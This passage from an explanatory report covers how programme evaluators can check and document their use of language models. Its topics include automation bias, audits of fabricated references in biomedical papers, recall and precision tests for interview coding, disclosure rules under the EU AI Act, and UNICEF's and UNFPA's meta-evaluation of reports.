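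An older experiment offers some support. In 2000 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported that people doing simulated flight tasks with an automated aid showed less automation bias when they expected to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Although the aid was much simpler than a language model and the volunteers did not have 200 background files to read, the experiment tested the effect of accountability directly.

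The recent experiments mostly test payment, which is a rough substitute. Beck and colleagues offered some participants a bonus for accuracy and found no consistent effect. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which the AI's advice was usually wrong. Rewarding accuracy made people ask for advice less often and answer more accurately. *Is That Clear?* (2026) also cites earlier research in which people relied less on bad advice once checking it became more worthwhile. So raising the stakes sometimes helps, perhaps depending on whether people can do anything differently, since a bonus won't improve the work of a crowdworker who is already reading the table as carefully as she can.

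The five experiments also showed that people with access to AI advice almost stopped saying "I don't know", which should worry evaluators. Rewarding accuracy made them say it slightly more often, but still far less often than people without AI. In the job-training case, the right conclusion about the parents who left might be that the interviews don't show why they left. A model will always supply a reason, and even a lead evaluator with a great deal at stake might accept it.

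A small bonus for an anonymous worker is also very different from a meeting at which the department's officials ask why childcare got half a page. A consultancy with several evaluations under way could test the effect of such a meeting on its own staff. It could tell a random half of its reviewers that they will have to defend their checks in one, and compare how many known errors each half finds.

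Until someone has such results, the most usable finding comes from Beck and colleagues' experiment, in which participants who had to enter the correct figure whenever they flagged one as wrong flagged fewer errors and accepted more false figures. Many review procedures have the same flaw, because approving takes one click and objecting requires a written comment. If the labour department requires written reasons only for departures from the model's labels, it will probably get fewer departures. It could instead ask for reasons for a random sample of all the labels, including those the team accepted, so that accepting a label also carries some work and risk.

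### Fabricated references in published papers

Researchers take responsibility for the references in their journal articles, and few checks are easier than confirming that a reference exists. Two large audits published in May 2026 measured how many nonexistent references still get into print.

In a letter in *The Lancet*, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues reported on 2.5 million biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of the papers. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) explains how the team identified them. For each reference with a PubMed number (an identifier in the main index of medical research), the team's software fetched the record with that number and compared it with what the paper claimed to cite. It filtered the mismatches, then searched for them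 in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The team counted a reference as fabricated if it appeared in none of these, and as an ordinary reference error if it appeared under a different number.

The rate of fabricated references rose from about four per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 51.3 at the end of 2025 and 56.9 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) describes this as a more than twelvefold rise. By the end of this period, about one paper in 277 had fabricated references, and most affected papers had only one or two.

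The software's precision was 91%, so roughly one in eleven of the references it classed as fabricated may be real. Practical Neurology notes that the team did not estimate how many fabricated references the software missed. It also notes that the audit couldn't determine what caused the fabricated references, since paper mills and deliberate fraud also produce them. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, quoted in Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), called the findings serious but said that the letter left out many details of its methods. An audit that relies on AI needs to explain how it was validated, just as an evaluation does.

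Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and from PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles. They searched for each title in two large indexes, used a language model to discard strings that probably weren't academic references and to clean up garbled titles, then searched Google Scholar for titles that were still unmatched. Some references matched nothing even before ChatGPT, because of typing errors and obscure sources, so the researchers counted only the increase over that earlier rate as hallucinated.

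The total of 146,932 for 2025 is therefore an estimate for a population and can't show that any particular reference is fake. The data stop in August 2025, so the total depends on the trend having continued for the rest of the year. By August the excess was 0.27% of references in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts working papers in the social sciences and law.

The two audits give very different rates of fabricated references where they overlap, so the level is much less well established than the trend. Papers in Zhao and colleagues' PubMed Central sample had about 51 references on average, so 0.27% comes to roughly 1,400 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, more than 25 times the *Lancet* rate. HealthDay reports that the *Lancet* team excluded the 23% of references without a PubMed number, which probably explains much of the gap. A paper that doesn't exist has no PubMed number,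 so the audit could include a fabricated reference only if it carried another paper's number. Zhao and colleagues' method could overcount if authors have begun to cite more sources that the indexes don't cover.

Existing checks stop only some of these references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of nonexistent references submitted to arXiv get past its moderators, who don't systematically audit reference lists. Among bioRxiv preprints that later appeared in journals, 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained in the published version. Hallucinated references were most common among authors working alone or in small teams. Larger teams may catch more errors, but small teams also tended to have less experienced authors.

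None of this measures how well people find fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments in which between 19.9% and 91.4% of model-generated references were fabricated, so authors may be removing many before they submit. Most of those that remain are there because nobody checked them. This is more encouraging for the signatory rule than the dermatology result is, because a signatory can decide to check. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former journal editors, argued in a commentary on the *Lancet* letter that journals should retract any paper with a hallucinated reference, partly so that authors would check their references more carefully. Topaz would retract only papers whose conclusions depend on the fabricated sources, and correct the others.

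### What automatic checkers can and can't do

A reference checker does roughly what the two audits did, but in seconds. It extracts the title, searches the indexes, compares the closest match and flags whatever it can't find. Topaz and colleagues want publishers to run such a check before peer review. Retraction Watch reports that Taylor & Francis sends papers back to their authors when references look suspect, and usually rejects papers with more than a small proportion of such references. PLOS, it reports, was still exploring options for screening. Tay, who heads data services at Singapore Management University's library, thinks the risk is especially serious for evidence syntheses, because later reviews may repeat an unreliable paper until it looks like consensus. In the *Lancet* audit, review articles had a 57% higher rate of fabrication than other papers.

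Evaluators would get less out of these tools than journals do. Of the 200 background files in the job-training case, most are monitoring reports, budgets and attendance records that no academic index contains. A checker would either skip them or flag nearly all of them. The team could solve this quite easily by numbering every file and having a simple program confirm that each citation in the report matches a file on the list. Academic indexes can also contain unreliable entries. Google Scholar creates entries for works that appear only in other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues found a rapidly growing number of these that they couldn't link to any real publication, so a fabricated reference may eventually pass the check if enough people copy it.

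A reviewer can use an index to check whether a source exists, but has to read and understand the passage to decide whether it supports a claim. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that inaccurate, biased or incomplete citations are the bigger problem and that "we are far from being able to even detect them".

Language models can try to find the errors, but the published tests are discouraging, though old. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025), researchers preparing a review of existing studies planted mistakes in a table of extracted data and asked a model to check it. The model approved nine of ten wrong publication dates. It also approved all 40 cells in which the researchers had swapped entries between columns or rows, and cited page numbers for them. A busy reviewer would find those page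 numbers reassuring, for the same reason that the dermatologists trusted CORA's citations.

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two models, Pixtral-Large and Qwen2.5-VL, on a set of manuscripts containing errors. The models found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when told to verify. With the ordinary request, neither noticed any case where the text reversed a trend in the data. Both models are well behind today's best, which would very likely do better, and a team could test this in an afternoon by planting its own errors.

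Omissions are the hardest errors to find because there is nothing on the page to look up, and *For the record* reports the same difficulty with clinical notes. Even a lead evaluator who knows about the parents who lacked childcare must decide whether they belong in the summary, and people disagree about such choices even when no AI is involved. The audit of discharge notes found six omissions in its 50 drafts, but 58% of the notes that physicians had written by hand for the same cases left out the same items.

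The team could look for omissions faster than by reading all 60 transcripts. Before opening the model's summary, it could list every reason it expects trainees to have had for leaving, then search the transcripts for related words such as "school", "sister" and "pick up". This search would probably find the trainee whose sister could no longer mind the children. It won't find a reason that nobody on the team thought of, so reading a random sample of transcripts is still the best protection against missing one.

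### Measuring it on evaluators

None of these experiments used an evaluation report, where errors could be easier or harder to find. The physicians worked alone for minutes on cases they had never seen. An evaluation team has weeks, can reopen the transcripts, and may have been in the room with some of the trainees, which should help. But a report contains hundreds of claims that depend on one another, and by the end the team is tired and has grown attached to its interpretation.

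The larger difficulty is that these experiments need known correct answers. Researchers can count missed errors because they know that a diagnosis is wrong or that a figure doesn't match the table, but nobody has a correct answer for how much weight the long-term unemployed should get. An experiment could test whether reviewers notice an unstated weighting in the model's conclusions, but not whether they chose the right weighting.

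For the parts that do have right answers, a consultancy could test its reviewers with a method that software engineers have used to estimate undiscovered bugs. Suppose the junior analyst secretly changes 12 of the model's interview labels to wrong ones. The lead evaluator then checks the coding as usual, and finds four of the 12 planted errors and five of the model's own. If the model's errors are about as hard to find as the planted ones, she has found about a third of them, so the model made about 15 and about ten are still in the report.

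This estimate is rough. With only 12 planted errors, her true detection rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 65%, and the planted errors may be easier to spot than the model's. Planting 40 would give a better estimate, though the analyst must keep a list so that he can remove them all afterwards. The labour department would still learn more about the coding from the rough estimate than from a signature, and the test would take the analyst about half a day.

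## Is there a record that others can check?

The planted-error test works only because the analyst keeps a list of the labels he changed. Without it, nobody could later tell his wrong labels from the model's. A team that keeps no record of how it used a model has this problem with its whole report. Suppose a former trainee complains, a year after publication, that the job-training report describes her as uncommitted. If the team kept only the finished text, the lead evaluator can't find the passage the label was based on or tell whether the analyst or the model chose it. She then can't explain or defend the label, even if she is willing to answer for it.

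The record she needs would fit on one row of a spreadsheet: transcript number, passage, label, model version, prompt, date and the initials of whoever checked it. Software can fill most of the row while the team works. Reconstructing it a year later may be impossible, because the team may have deleted the chats and the supplier may have replaced the model.

### What authors have to declare

The joint statement on evidence synthesis, which makes authors ultimately responsible for their reviews, also lists what they should report about the AI tools they use. Flemyng and colleagues ask for each tool's name and version, the dates of use, its purpose, and the parts of the review it affected. Authors should justify using the tool and report the validation behind it. They should disclose who funded it and any financial or other interest they have in it, describe its limitations, and comment on how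 each one could have affected the result.

The comment on limitations is the hardest item to write and probably the most useful. In the job-training case it might read: "The model tends to miss uncommon reasons for leaving, so the report may understate the need for childcare." An official reading this would know what to ask about. The model's name and version would be much less useful to her, although a technical reviewer would need them.

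Flemyng and colleagues supply a template to use in the protocol, with blanks for the tool, its purpose, the justification and the limitations. Readers can then compare the plan with what the authors did. Flemyng and colleagues also ask authors to publish their prompts, outputs, data and code where possible and practical, and to describe how they verified the outputs.

The duty to declare AI use applies when the AI makes or suggests judgements. This covers deciding which studies to include, extracting data, rating the certainty of the evidence and drafting a plain-language summary. The duty generally doesn't apply to tools that only improved spelling, grammar or the structure of the manuscript.

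The exemption for spelling is sensible, since a declaration that lists every spell-checker would bury the important items. The exemption for structure is more doubtful. If a model moves the words "below the agreed standard" from the first page of the job-training report to page 30, it has changed only the structure, but a budget official who reads only the first page will reach a different verdict. The International Science Council (2026) has proposed a threshold that depends more on the effect of the AI use than on the type of task. Researchers would disclose any use that "substantively shapes or replaces human judgement" or has another substantive influence on the research. The council points out that language editing may be routine in some fields and substantive in others, such as philosophy. The move to page 30 would meet this threshold, but it would be disclosed only if somebody noticed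 that it mattered.

The UN's World Food Programme (WFP, 2025) sets stricter terms for the teams that evaluate its work. They need written approval from its evaluation office before using AI. They must then describe the planned use in the inception report, the detailed plan that evaluators submit near the start. They must also document their methods and checks, provide the documents on request, and supply evidence that a person reviewed the AI's output before they relied on it.

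These terms come closer to accountability in Bovens's sense than a published declaration does, because a specific office can ask for the documents. But WFP's brief doesn't define proof of review or say how long the files must be kept. A signed form might be enough, and the consultancy might be free to delete its files a month after the final payment.

### Labels for people's and models' shares of the work

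A full declaration can run to several pages, and few readers will open it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, use a much shorter form. They examined 18 assessments of ten mathematical results that OpenAI announced in August, and distinguished three kinds of authorship. "H" means a person wrote the review and disclosed no material contribution from generative AI. "HA" means a person wrote it with material AI assistance and disclosed this. "AH" means AI produced or led the analysis, and a human reviewer then independently checked it, adopted it and took ownership of it.

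Sienicki and Sienicki leave a review unclassified if the archive doesn't show how the reviewer worked. They do not take a missing disclosure as evidence that the reviewer worked without AI. Evaluation offices would do well to copy this rule, since they will hold many reports that don't mention AI.

The labels were designed for reviews of proofs, and a programme evaluation would need one for each chapter. In the job-training report, the employment figures might be H, the recommendation HA and the interview coding AH, but the coding would qualify as AH only if somebody had independently checked it. The scheme has no label for AI-led analysis that someone signed after a quick look, and the labour department would probably most like to know about that kind.

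One case from the audit shows how a good record can correct the checkers themselves. An early review of one of the ten results reported what looked like an error in a formula. The formula concerned the probability of failure, which the mathematicians had marked with a bar over a symbol. Software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar, so the reviewers were examining the probability of success. Their objection was plausible for the altered formula and irrelevant to the real one. They found the mistake by going back to the typeset manuscript, withdrew the objection, and left it on record with an explanation. (Sienicki and Sienicki took part in that review, so they are not independent judges of it, as they disclose.)

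The same thing could happen to an interview. If transcription software drops the "not" from "I was not bored", the model and the analyst may both correctly label a sentence that the interviewee never said. Only someone who checks the recording can find the error, so the team should keep the recordings at least until the period for objections has passed.

Sienicki and Sienicki also propose a standard header for each review. It would identify the exact version of the document under review with a checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters them. It would also list the reviewer's expertise, what the reviewer checked, any material AI use, and what remains unresolved. An evaluation report could carry a similar header on its second page. The department would learn more from an entry listing what nobody had checked than from most assurances of human oversight.

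### What European law requires of published reports

The EU's AI Act protects readers who don't know that a model wrote the text they are reading. Article 50(4) requires an organisation that uses AI to generate or alter text to disclose this if it publishes the text to inform the public on matters of public interest. The organisation is exempt if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

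This rule has applied since 2 August 2026. The EU postponed other parts of the Act this summer, but Mondaq's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that those were the rules for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* describes one grace period. It applied only to toolmakers, who had until 2 December to start putting machine-readable marks in the output of systems that were already on the market.

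In guidelines adopted on 20 July, the European Commission (2026) includes public administration and public services among matters of public interest. The rule would therefore almost certainly cover a published evaluation of a government training course. It would not cover a report kept on the department's internal network, because the public can't read it. The rule applies according to the date of publication, so a team can't avoid it by drafting the text before August.

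Under the Commission's standard for human review, people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement must deliberately examine the substance of the text and at least check its facts. A grammar check isn't enough, and neither is an editorial policy that nobody applies or a review by another AI system. Any substantive change that an AI makes after the sign-off cancels the exemption. If the department's press office uses a model to turn the signed report into a 300-word web page, that page needs a label unless somebody competent reviews it. The Commission also wants the public to be able to find the name and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility.

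Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the lower of the two applies, so a consultancy with a turnover of 400,000 euros could be fined at most 12,000 euros.

The exemption is a version of the signatory rule, because a named party and a real review take the place of the label. Oddly, the better a team reviews its evaluation report, the less the law requires it to tell readers about its use of AI. This matters because review can leave most errors in place, as it did in the recent experiments, where doctors corrected only about a third of them. The label wasn't meant as a warning about quality either. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) explains that the purpose of disclosure is to inform people about a text's artificial origin, not to tell them whether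 they can trust it.

The law may still encourage better records indirectly, because regulators can ask an organisation how it complied, and one that relied on the exemption will want notes from the review. These notes don't have to be public, so the department should ask for a copy.

### Testing the model before relying on it

A statement that "the team validated the model" is hard to check unless the team reports what it measured. The most practical guidance on this from evaluators is *Balancing Innovation and Rigor* (2025), a joint note by the evaluation offices of the World Bank and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency. It recommends testing and rewriting prompts repeatedly, using a representative sample, and measuring performance with metrics that suit the task.

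Suppose the team in the job-training case has divided the 60 interviews into 1,000 excerpts. The lead evaluator and the analyst label some of these by hand as a validation sample. The sample should contain excerpts from trainees, instructors and employers in roughly the same proportions as the whole set, because a model that labels trainees' excerpts accurately may mislabel those from employers.

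The team uses part of the sample to improve the prompt. The first version might list "low commitment" as a label without defining it, and the model might then apply it to everyone who left early. The analyst reads these mistakes and adds an instruction to use the label only where a trainee gives lack of interest as a reason. After a few rounds, the team runs the final prompt once on labelled excerpts it has held back, and it should report the score from that run. A score on the excerpts used to fix the prompt would be too high, because the analyst kept rewriting the prompt until it worked on them.

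The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group recommends using separate datasets to develop, test and apply a method. Presenters at gLOCAL Evaluation Week (2026) described methodically testing many prompts before relying on ChatGPT to remove identifying details from interview data.

### How a good score can hide a missing theme

The choice of metric matters most when a theme is rare. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 excerpts concern childcare and the team knows the right label for every excerpt. The model's results are as follows.

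| | Excerpt concerns childcare | Excerpt doesn't concern childcare |
|---|---|---|
| Model applies the label | 12 | 8 |
| Model doesn't apply it | 28 | 952 |

Accuracy is the share of all excerpts that the model classifies correctly. Here it is (12 + 952) / 1,000, or 96.4%, which would look excellent in an annex even though a model that never used the childcare label would score 96.0%.

Recall is the share of real childcare excerpts that the model finds, here 12 out of 40, or 30%. Precision is the share of the model's childcare labels that are right, here 12 out of 20, or 60%. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.40. F1 is low whenever precision or recall is low, so a model can't get a good score just by labelling very cautiously or freely.

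Recall is the important number for the labour department. The model missed 28 of the 40 passages in which people talked about childcare, so a report that relied on its counts would present a serious obstacle as a minor complaint.

The usual spot check wouldn't reveal this. A lead evaluator who reads the 20 excerpts in the childcare theme will find eight that don't belong and can remove them. The theme will then look correct, but she has measured only precision. The 28 missing excerpts are under "low commitment" or have no label.

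A small random sample doesn't help much either. A sample of 100 excerpts would contain about four on childcare. If it contains exactly four, a model with a true recall of 30% still has about a one in twelve chance of finding at least three of them and appearing to have a recall of 75% or more.

It's more efficient to sample from the 980 excerpts that the model did not label as childcare. Suppose the team reads 200 of these at random and finds six that do concern childcare. Scaling up by 980/200 suggests that the model missed about 29, so its recall is about 12 / (12 + 29), or 29%. The plausible range is wide, from roughly 15% to 50%, but even 50% would be a clear failure. Including the 20 labelled excerpts, the team reads 220 excerpts instead of 1,000, which takes less than four hours at a minute each.

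Real models have shown the same pattern. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) tested models from the Mistral, Qwen and Llama families on evaluative language. When the task was only to decide whether a passage was evaluative, the Mistral model's precision and recall were both about 0.7. When the models sorted passages into finer categories, precision was high (0.85 for the Mistral model), but recall fell to between 0.22 and 0.31. Stronger models are available and may well do much better, but the team can only find out by measuring recall on its own interviews.

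### What the World Bank's evaluators found, and what counts as good enough

The World Bank and IFAD note reports four experiments. The models classified text with satisfactory recall, precision and F1. In one evaluation, the World Bank group accepted a recall of 0.75 and a precision of 0.60 for an initial literature search, where few of the candidate studies were relevant. At those rates, a search of a collection with 100 relevant studies would return 75 of them and 50 irrelevant ones, for an F1 of about 0.67.

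A junior analyst can easily remove 50 irrelevant studies, so low precision does little harm at this stage. The 25 missing studies are more worrying. According to the estimate in the joint statement, a person who screens abstracts alone misses about half as many. That comparison is loose because the tasks differ, and later search steps may recover some of the missing studies. The World Bank group wants higher scores for tasks with more at stake, such as judging whether a set of projects met its targets.

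Summaries often have no single right answer to compare with, so the group judges them on faithfulness (whether the summary is factually consistent with its source), relevance (whether it contains the most important content) and coherence (the quality of the sentences). The models scored highly on all three for summarising and synthesising text, but the note reports remaining problems with completeness and relevance in synthesis and in extracting information.

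These criteria are not equally useful to someone who has to answer for the report. A summary that leaves out the parents who lacked childcare can get full marks for faithfulness and coherence. Only a score for relevance or completeness would reveal the omission, and only someone who knows the interviews can give one. An average across the criteria would hide the omission, much as accuracy did above.

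The World Bank group began working with language models in spring 2023 and published the note in May 2025, so all the models it tested are at least a year and a half old. Current models would probably score higher, but the procedure is still useful because a team can run it on any model in a few days.

The team should decide what score is good enough before it sees the results. Otherwise a consultancy on a fixed price would be tempted to accept 0.65 simply because that was the score it got. If the inception report sets a minimum recall of 0.80 for any theme that could affect the recommendation, the department can hold the team to it, even though the right minimum is debatable.

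### When people disagree about the right label

All these metrics treat the human labels as correct. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the formulas assume a true classification, which usually comes from a person. If the analyst wrongly labels a passage "low commitment" and the model correctly labels it "childcare", the metrics count the model's label as an error.

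The team should have two people label the same excerpts separately and report how often they agree. If they agree on only 70% of the excerpts, a model that matches one of them 72% of the time is doing about as well as anyone could expect. A report that gave only the 72% would make the model look poor, when the problem may be that nobody has defined the labels clearly.

Causal Map, which works on methods for analysing text in evaluations, offers a test for such cases. The first step is to check whether people given the same task would produce similar answers. If they would, the AI's answers should fall within the range of the human ones and be randomly spread. Without the last condition, a biased model could pass. Suppose three evaluators rate how strongly each of 50 trainees wanted to finish the course, and they usually differ by a point or two on a ten-point scale. A model whose ratings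 always match the harshest evaluator's stays within the human range, but it makes the group as a whole look less motivated than most of the evaluators think it is. Causal Map presents this as a test of rigour and warns that passing it doesn't guarantee a good result.

### Why evaluators may keep quiet

All of this depends on people admitting they used a model. Sagmeister, the evaluator of UN programmes, suspects that many colleagues use AI more than they say, and there is experimental evidence that they have a reason to hide it. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, found that people trust someone less after learning that the person used AI, because they see the work as less legitimate. According to the news site Verdict, the research consisted of 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people.

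Schilke and Reimann tried different ways of wording the disclosure, and none prevented the loss of trust. Making disclosure mandatory or telling people about the AI use beforehand didn't help either. Reimann adds in University of Arizona News' *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* that the effect appeared even among people who frequently used AI.

Concealing AI use is risky, however, because being exposed later damages trust even more than disclosing does, according to University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*. In an invented example, disclosure lowers a client's trust in a consultant by ten points, and exposure lowers it by 25. If the consultant cares only about trust, disclosing is the better choice only if the chance of exposure is above 40%. But a client who never asks for the working files probably exposes far fewer than 40%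 of the consultants who conceal their AI use.

The department can improve these odds by requiring the files and opening a few at random. It can also require every bidder to fill in the same declaration. Schilke and Reimann's results suggest that officials would then trust all the bidders a little less, but an honest firm would no longer lose the contract to a competitor that kept quiet. An unenforced requirement would make things worse, because only honest firms would be penalised. *From policing authors to stewarding science* (Abulibdeh, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) finds that most medical journals now have AI policies, but that these focus narrowly on authorship and disclosure and leave critical gaps in enforcement.

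Clients may be right to lose some trust when they learn that a model coded the interviews, if reviewers miss many of the model's errors. But disclosing only that AI was used lowers trust in careful and careless teams alike. Reporting the team's recall on each theme as well gives clients a way to tell them apart. Nobody seems to have tested whether clients would respond to such figures, and the researchers don't know whether the loss of trust will fade as AI becomes more common.

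### Whether anyone could repeat the analysis

In most fields, a checker who doubts a result can try to repeat it. With a commercial model, this may be impossible after a year or two because the supplier has replaced or withdrawn the version the team used. The name, version and date in the declaration will then identify a model that is no longer available. Even while the version is available, it may produce a different summary each time, as in Jacob's example of two evaluators with the same prompt.

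While the team still has the model, it can measure this instability by running the final prompt on the 1,000 excerpts three times and comparing the labels. If 60 excerpts change labels between runs, the analyst should read those 60 and decide which labels are right. Repeated runs will not reveal errors that the model makes every time, so a stable result still needs the accuracy tests. A team that expects a dispute could also download a model, store its files and run it on its own computers. The auditor could then use exactly the same model later, though it might be weaker than one the team could use online.

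For most purposes, though, an auditor doesn't need to run the model again. If the record links each label to a passage, the auditor can open transcript 23, read what the trainee said and decide whether "low commitment" is fair. This works even if the supplier has gone out of business. Checking a sentence such as "childcare was a minor factor" is harder, because no single passage supports it. The team should attach a count and a list of excerpts to every such sentence, so that the auditor can check the count and look for missing excerpts.

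### What a model's explanation adds to the record

Evaluators may be tempted to fill the record with the model's own explanations, since a model can easily generate one for every label. The World Bank group recommends asking for these explanations while refining a prompt, which can help a lot. If the model's explanation for "low commitment" is that the trainee stopped attending without notice, the analyst can see that the prompt doesn't distinguish a person's behaviour from her reasons, and can correct it.

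The group also describes justifications as a way to gauge the model's reasoning but, as Ng and Ng warned, an explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer. The team could test the explanations by giving the model 20 excerpts with labels that the analyst knows are wrong and asking it to justify them. If the model justifies the wrong labels as fluently as the right ones, its explanations are no evidence that a label is correct.

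An exact quotation makes a better entry because a simple program can confirm that the words appear in the transcript, and a person can then judge whether they support the label. But quotations exist only for the labels that the model applied. To check for labels it missed, the auditor needs access to all the transcripts.

That access is the hardest part of the record to arrange. The trainees spoke in confidence, some about instructors who still work for the department, so the team can't publish the transcripts and shouldn't simply give them to the officials who run the course. It could publish the prompts, the test scores and the declaration, and deposit the transcripts and labels with a public auditor or a university archive under a confidentiality agreement. The consent form would have to mention the deposit before the first interview, because the team can't easily ask 60 people for permission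 afterwards.

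## Can evaluating the evaluation catch what its authors missed?

A good record protects people only if someone outside the team reads it. This outside review is called meta-evaluation, and several large organisations now do it routinely. Whether it would catch faults a model adds to a report depends on what the meta-evaluator looks at.

Many evaluators follow the American *Program Evaluation Standards*, which come from the Joint Committee on Standards for Educational Evaluation and were last revised in 2010. The 30 standards are divided into five groups, the last of which deals with accountability. The first accountability standard requires evaluators to document their purposes, designs, procedures, data and outcomes in full. The second requires them to examine their own evaluation against the standards, which is internal meta-evaluation. Under the third, sponsors, clients and evaluators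 should "encourage" external meta-evaluation by somebody else.

In the job-training case, a colleague of the lead evaluator could do the internal check and the labour department could hire an outsider for the external one, but neither is required to. The short statement of the third standard doesn't specify who pays or what happens if the result is bad. Another standard, on accuracy, requires evaluators to document clearly and completely the reasoning that leads from the information to the conclusions. The committee wrote this long before language models could draft a report, but it fits the problem well. If a model wrote the conclusions from the team's notes, the team has no such reasoning to document until one of them works it out.

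*Program Evaluations Metaevaluation Checklist* (Stufflebeam, 2012) turned the standards into a scoring procedure. Each of the 30 standards has ten checkpoints, and an evaluation that meets two or fewer is rated "Poor" on that standard. Stufflebeam recommended failing an evaluation outright if it is Poor on certain standards, including the one on justified conclusions. Clear writing and a good account of the background therefore couldn't make up for an unjustified verdict.

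Meta-evaluation practice varies a lot. Ayoo, Leeming and Huff (2024) found in *Meta-evaluation* that the field has no consensus on how to conduct a meta-evaluation or which standards to use.

### How UNICEF rates its reports

The UN children's agency, UNICEF, has one of the most developed systems, GEROS. The *Global Evaluation Report Oversight System (GEROS) Guidance Handbook* describes the procedure as of 2020. UNICEF has since issued a new edition, so some details may have changed.

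A UNICEF office uploads its finished evaluation report to a central database, and an outside company assesses it. The company's rater reads the executive summary, skims the rest, and checks the terms of reference to see what the office had asked for. The rater then goes through the whole report section by section, filling in a form with 22 questions, each divided into indicators. For each indicator, the rater enters "Yes", "Partially" or "No" and explains why, or leaves it unrated if it isn't relevant.

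A spreadsheet combines the ratings into a score for each of nine sections, then an overall score. Findings count for 25% of the total, methodology for 20% and recommendations for 15%. Conclusions and lessons together count for 10%, as do principles such as ethics and gender equality. The executive summary, the background, the statement of purpose and the structure of the report count for 5% each. The rater can adjust ratings that seem inconsistent with the total.

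Each report receives one of five grades, from Exceptional down to Unsatisfactory, each with advice to readers. Decision makers may use a Satisfactory report "with confidence" but "cannot rely on" an Unsatisfactory one.

The head of the office gets a letter explaining the grade, and UNICEF posts the assessment online beside the report. A yearly report describes patterns across all the assessments. A bad grade doesn't stop an evaluation report from coming out, because the raters start only after the evaluation is final, as UNICEF (2020) explains in a review of its quality assurance. Managers still have to respond to the recommendations of an Unsatisfactory report, though they can identify findings they intend to check against other data. The feedback is meant to improve the office's next evaluation.

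Bad grades are also rare. According to UNICEF's *Global Evaluation Reports Oversight System (GEROS)*, raters reviewed 127 evaluations for 2024, and 83% met or exceeded the standards. None was rated Unsatisfactory, for the eighth year running. The UN Population Fund (UNFPA) uses a similar form and the same outside firm as UNICEF. According to UNFPA's *Annual report on the evaluation function, 2025* (2026), every evaluation managed by the central evaluation office was rated "highly satisfactory", and only two country programme evaluations were rated as low as "fair".

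These grades may well be deserved, because both agencies check evaluations while they are under way and offices have a reason to follow the standards when they expect a public grade. But the grades are less informative when raters have less access to the evidence.

### Whether the raters ask about AI

UNICEF (2026) told its Executive Board that AI had allowed a rapid increase in syntheses of past evaluations, and that this required human oversight, comparison between sources and "targeted quality assurance". The public description of UNICEF's new handbook, *Global Evaluation Report Oversight System (GEROS)* (2025), mentions ethics, equity, disability, gender equality and human rights, but not AI. It is unclear from the description whether any of the handbook's indicators cover AI.

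Other organisations' instructions to raters are similar. UNFPA's *Guidance on evaluation quality assurance and assessment* (2024) normally requires two outside reviewers for each report and tells them to consult the plan that the evaluators wrote at the start. It doesn't mention AI. The Global Green Growth Institute (GGGI), an intergovernmental organisation, approved its *Evaluation Quality Standard and Guidance* in May 2026. None of the standard's twelve criteria mentions AI either, but one requires the report to summarise its main methods of analysis and explain any significant departure from the agreed design. A strict rater could use that criterion to mark down a team that let a model code the interviews and left this out of the report, but only if the rater found out about it.

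UNFPA has gone further with its evaluators than with its raters. UNFPA (2026) describes an evaluation of its humanitarian work that drew on more than 1,500 documents and over 600 interviews and group discussions. The team used Google's NotebookLM to summarise transcripts, extract passages and compare countries. The evaluation office requires transparency about AI, so the report has an annex explaining which tools the team used at each stage and how.

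An annex like this gives a rater something to ask about. According to UNFPA, the evaluators reviewed all the AI output and corrected or discarded whatever was inaccurate or biased. A rater could ask how many outputs they corrected. If the answer were 40 out of 600, the rater would know that the review had found problems and could ask to see a few of the corrections. An answer of none would mean either that the tool had performed remarkably well or that the evaluators hadn't read its output closely.

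### What a reader of the text can't see

UNICEF's handbook says that a good assessment "does not second-guess the evaluation process itself", so a well-written report with false evidence can get a good grade. The limit is still reasonable, because a rater who has never visited the country shouldn't overrule a team that spent months there, and a rater who had to redo the analysis could assess only a handful of reports a year.

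A GEROS rater who received the job-training report would probably notice a conclusion that the evidence doesn't support, such as the claim that the course "transformed trainees' prospects". An executive summary that mentioned only "improved employment outcomes" should also lose marks, because the rater reads both the summary and the findings.

The rater can't see the other faults in the text. They won't spot a fabricated reference or a misused study without checking the source, and they don't have the transcripts that mention the missing parents. They might even give the interview chapter high marks, because it describes its methods clearly, quotes several trainees and draws conclusions that follow from its findings.

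Raters can be very exact about what they do see. In UNFPA's *Evaluation Quality Assessment Grid* (2024) for an evaluation of the agency's resilience during Covid-19, the reviewer rated the executive summary "Partially" on one indicator because it was nine pages long and the limit was seven. If three indicators share the summary's five points, as on UNICEF's form, and "Partially" earns half marks, as on UNFPA's, the two extra pages would lower the score by about 0.8 points out of 100, while leaving out the parents would not lower the job-training report's score at all.

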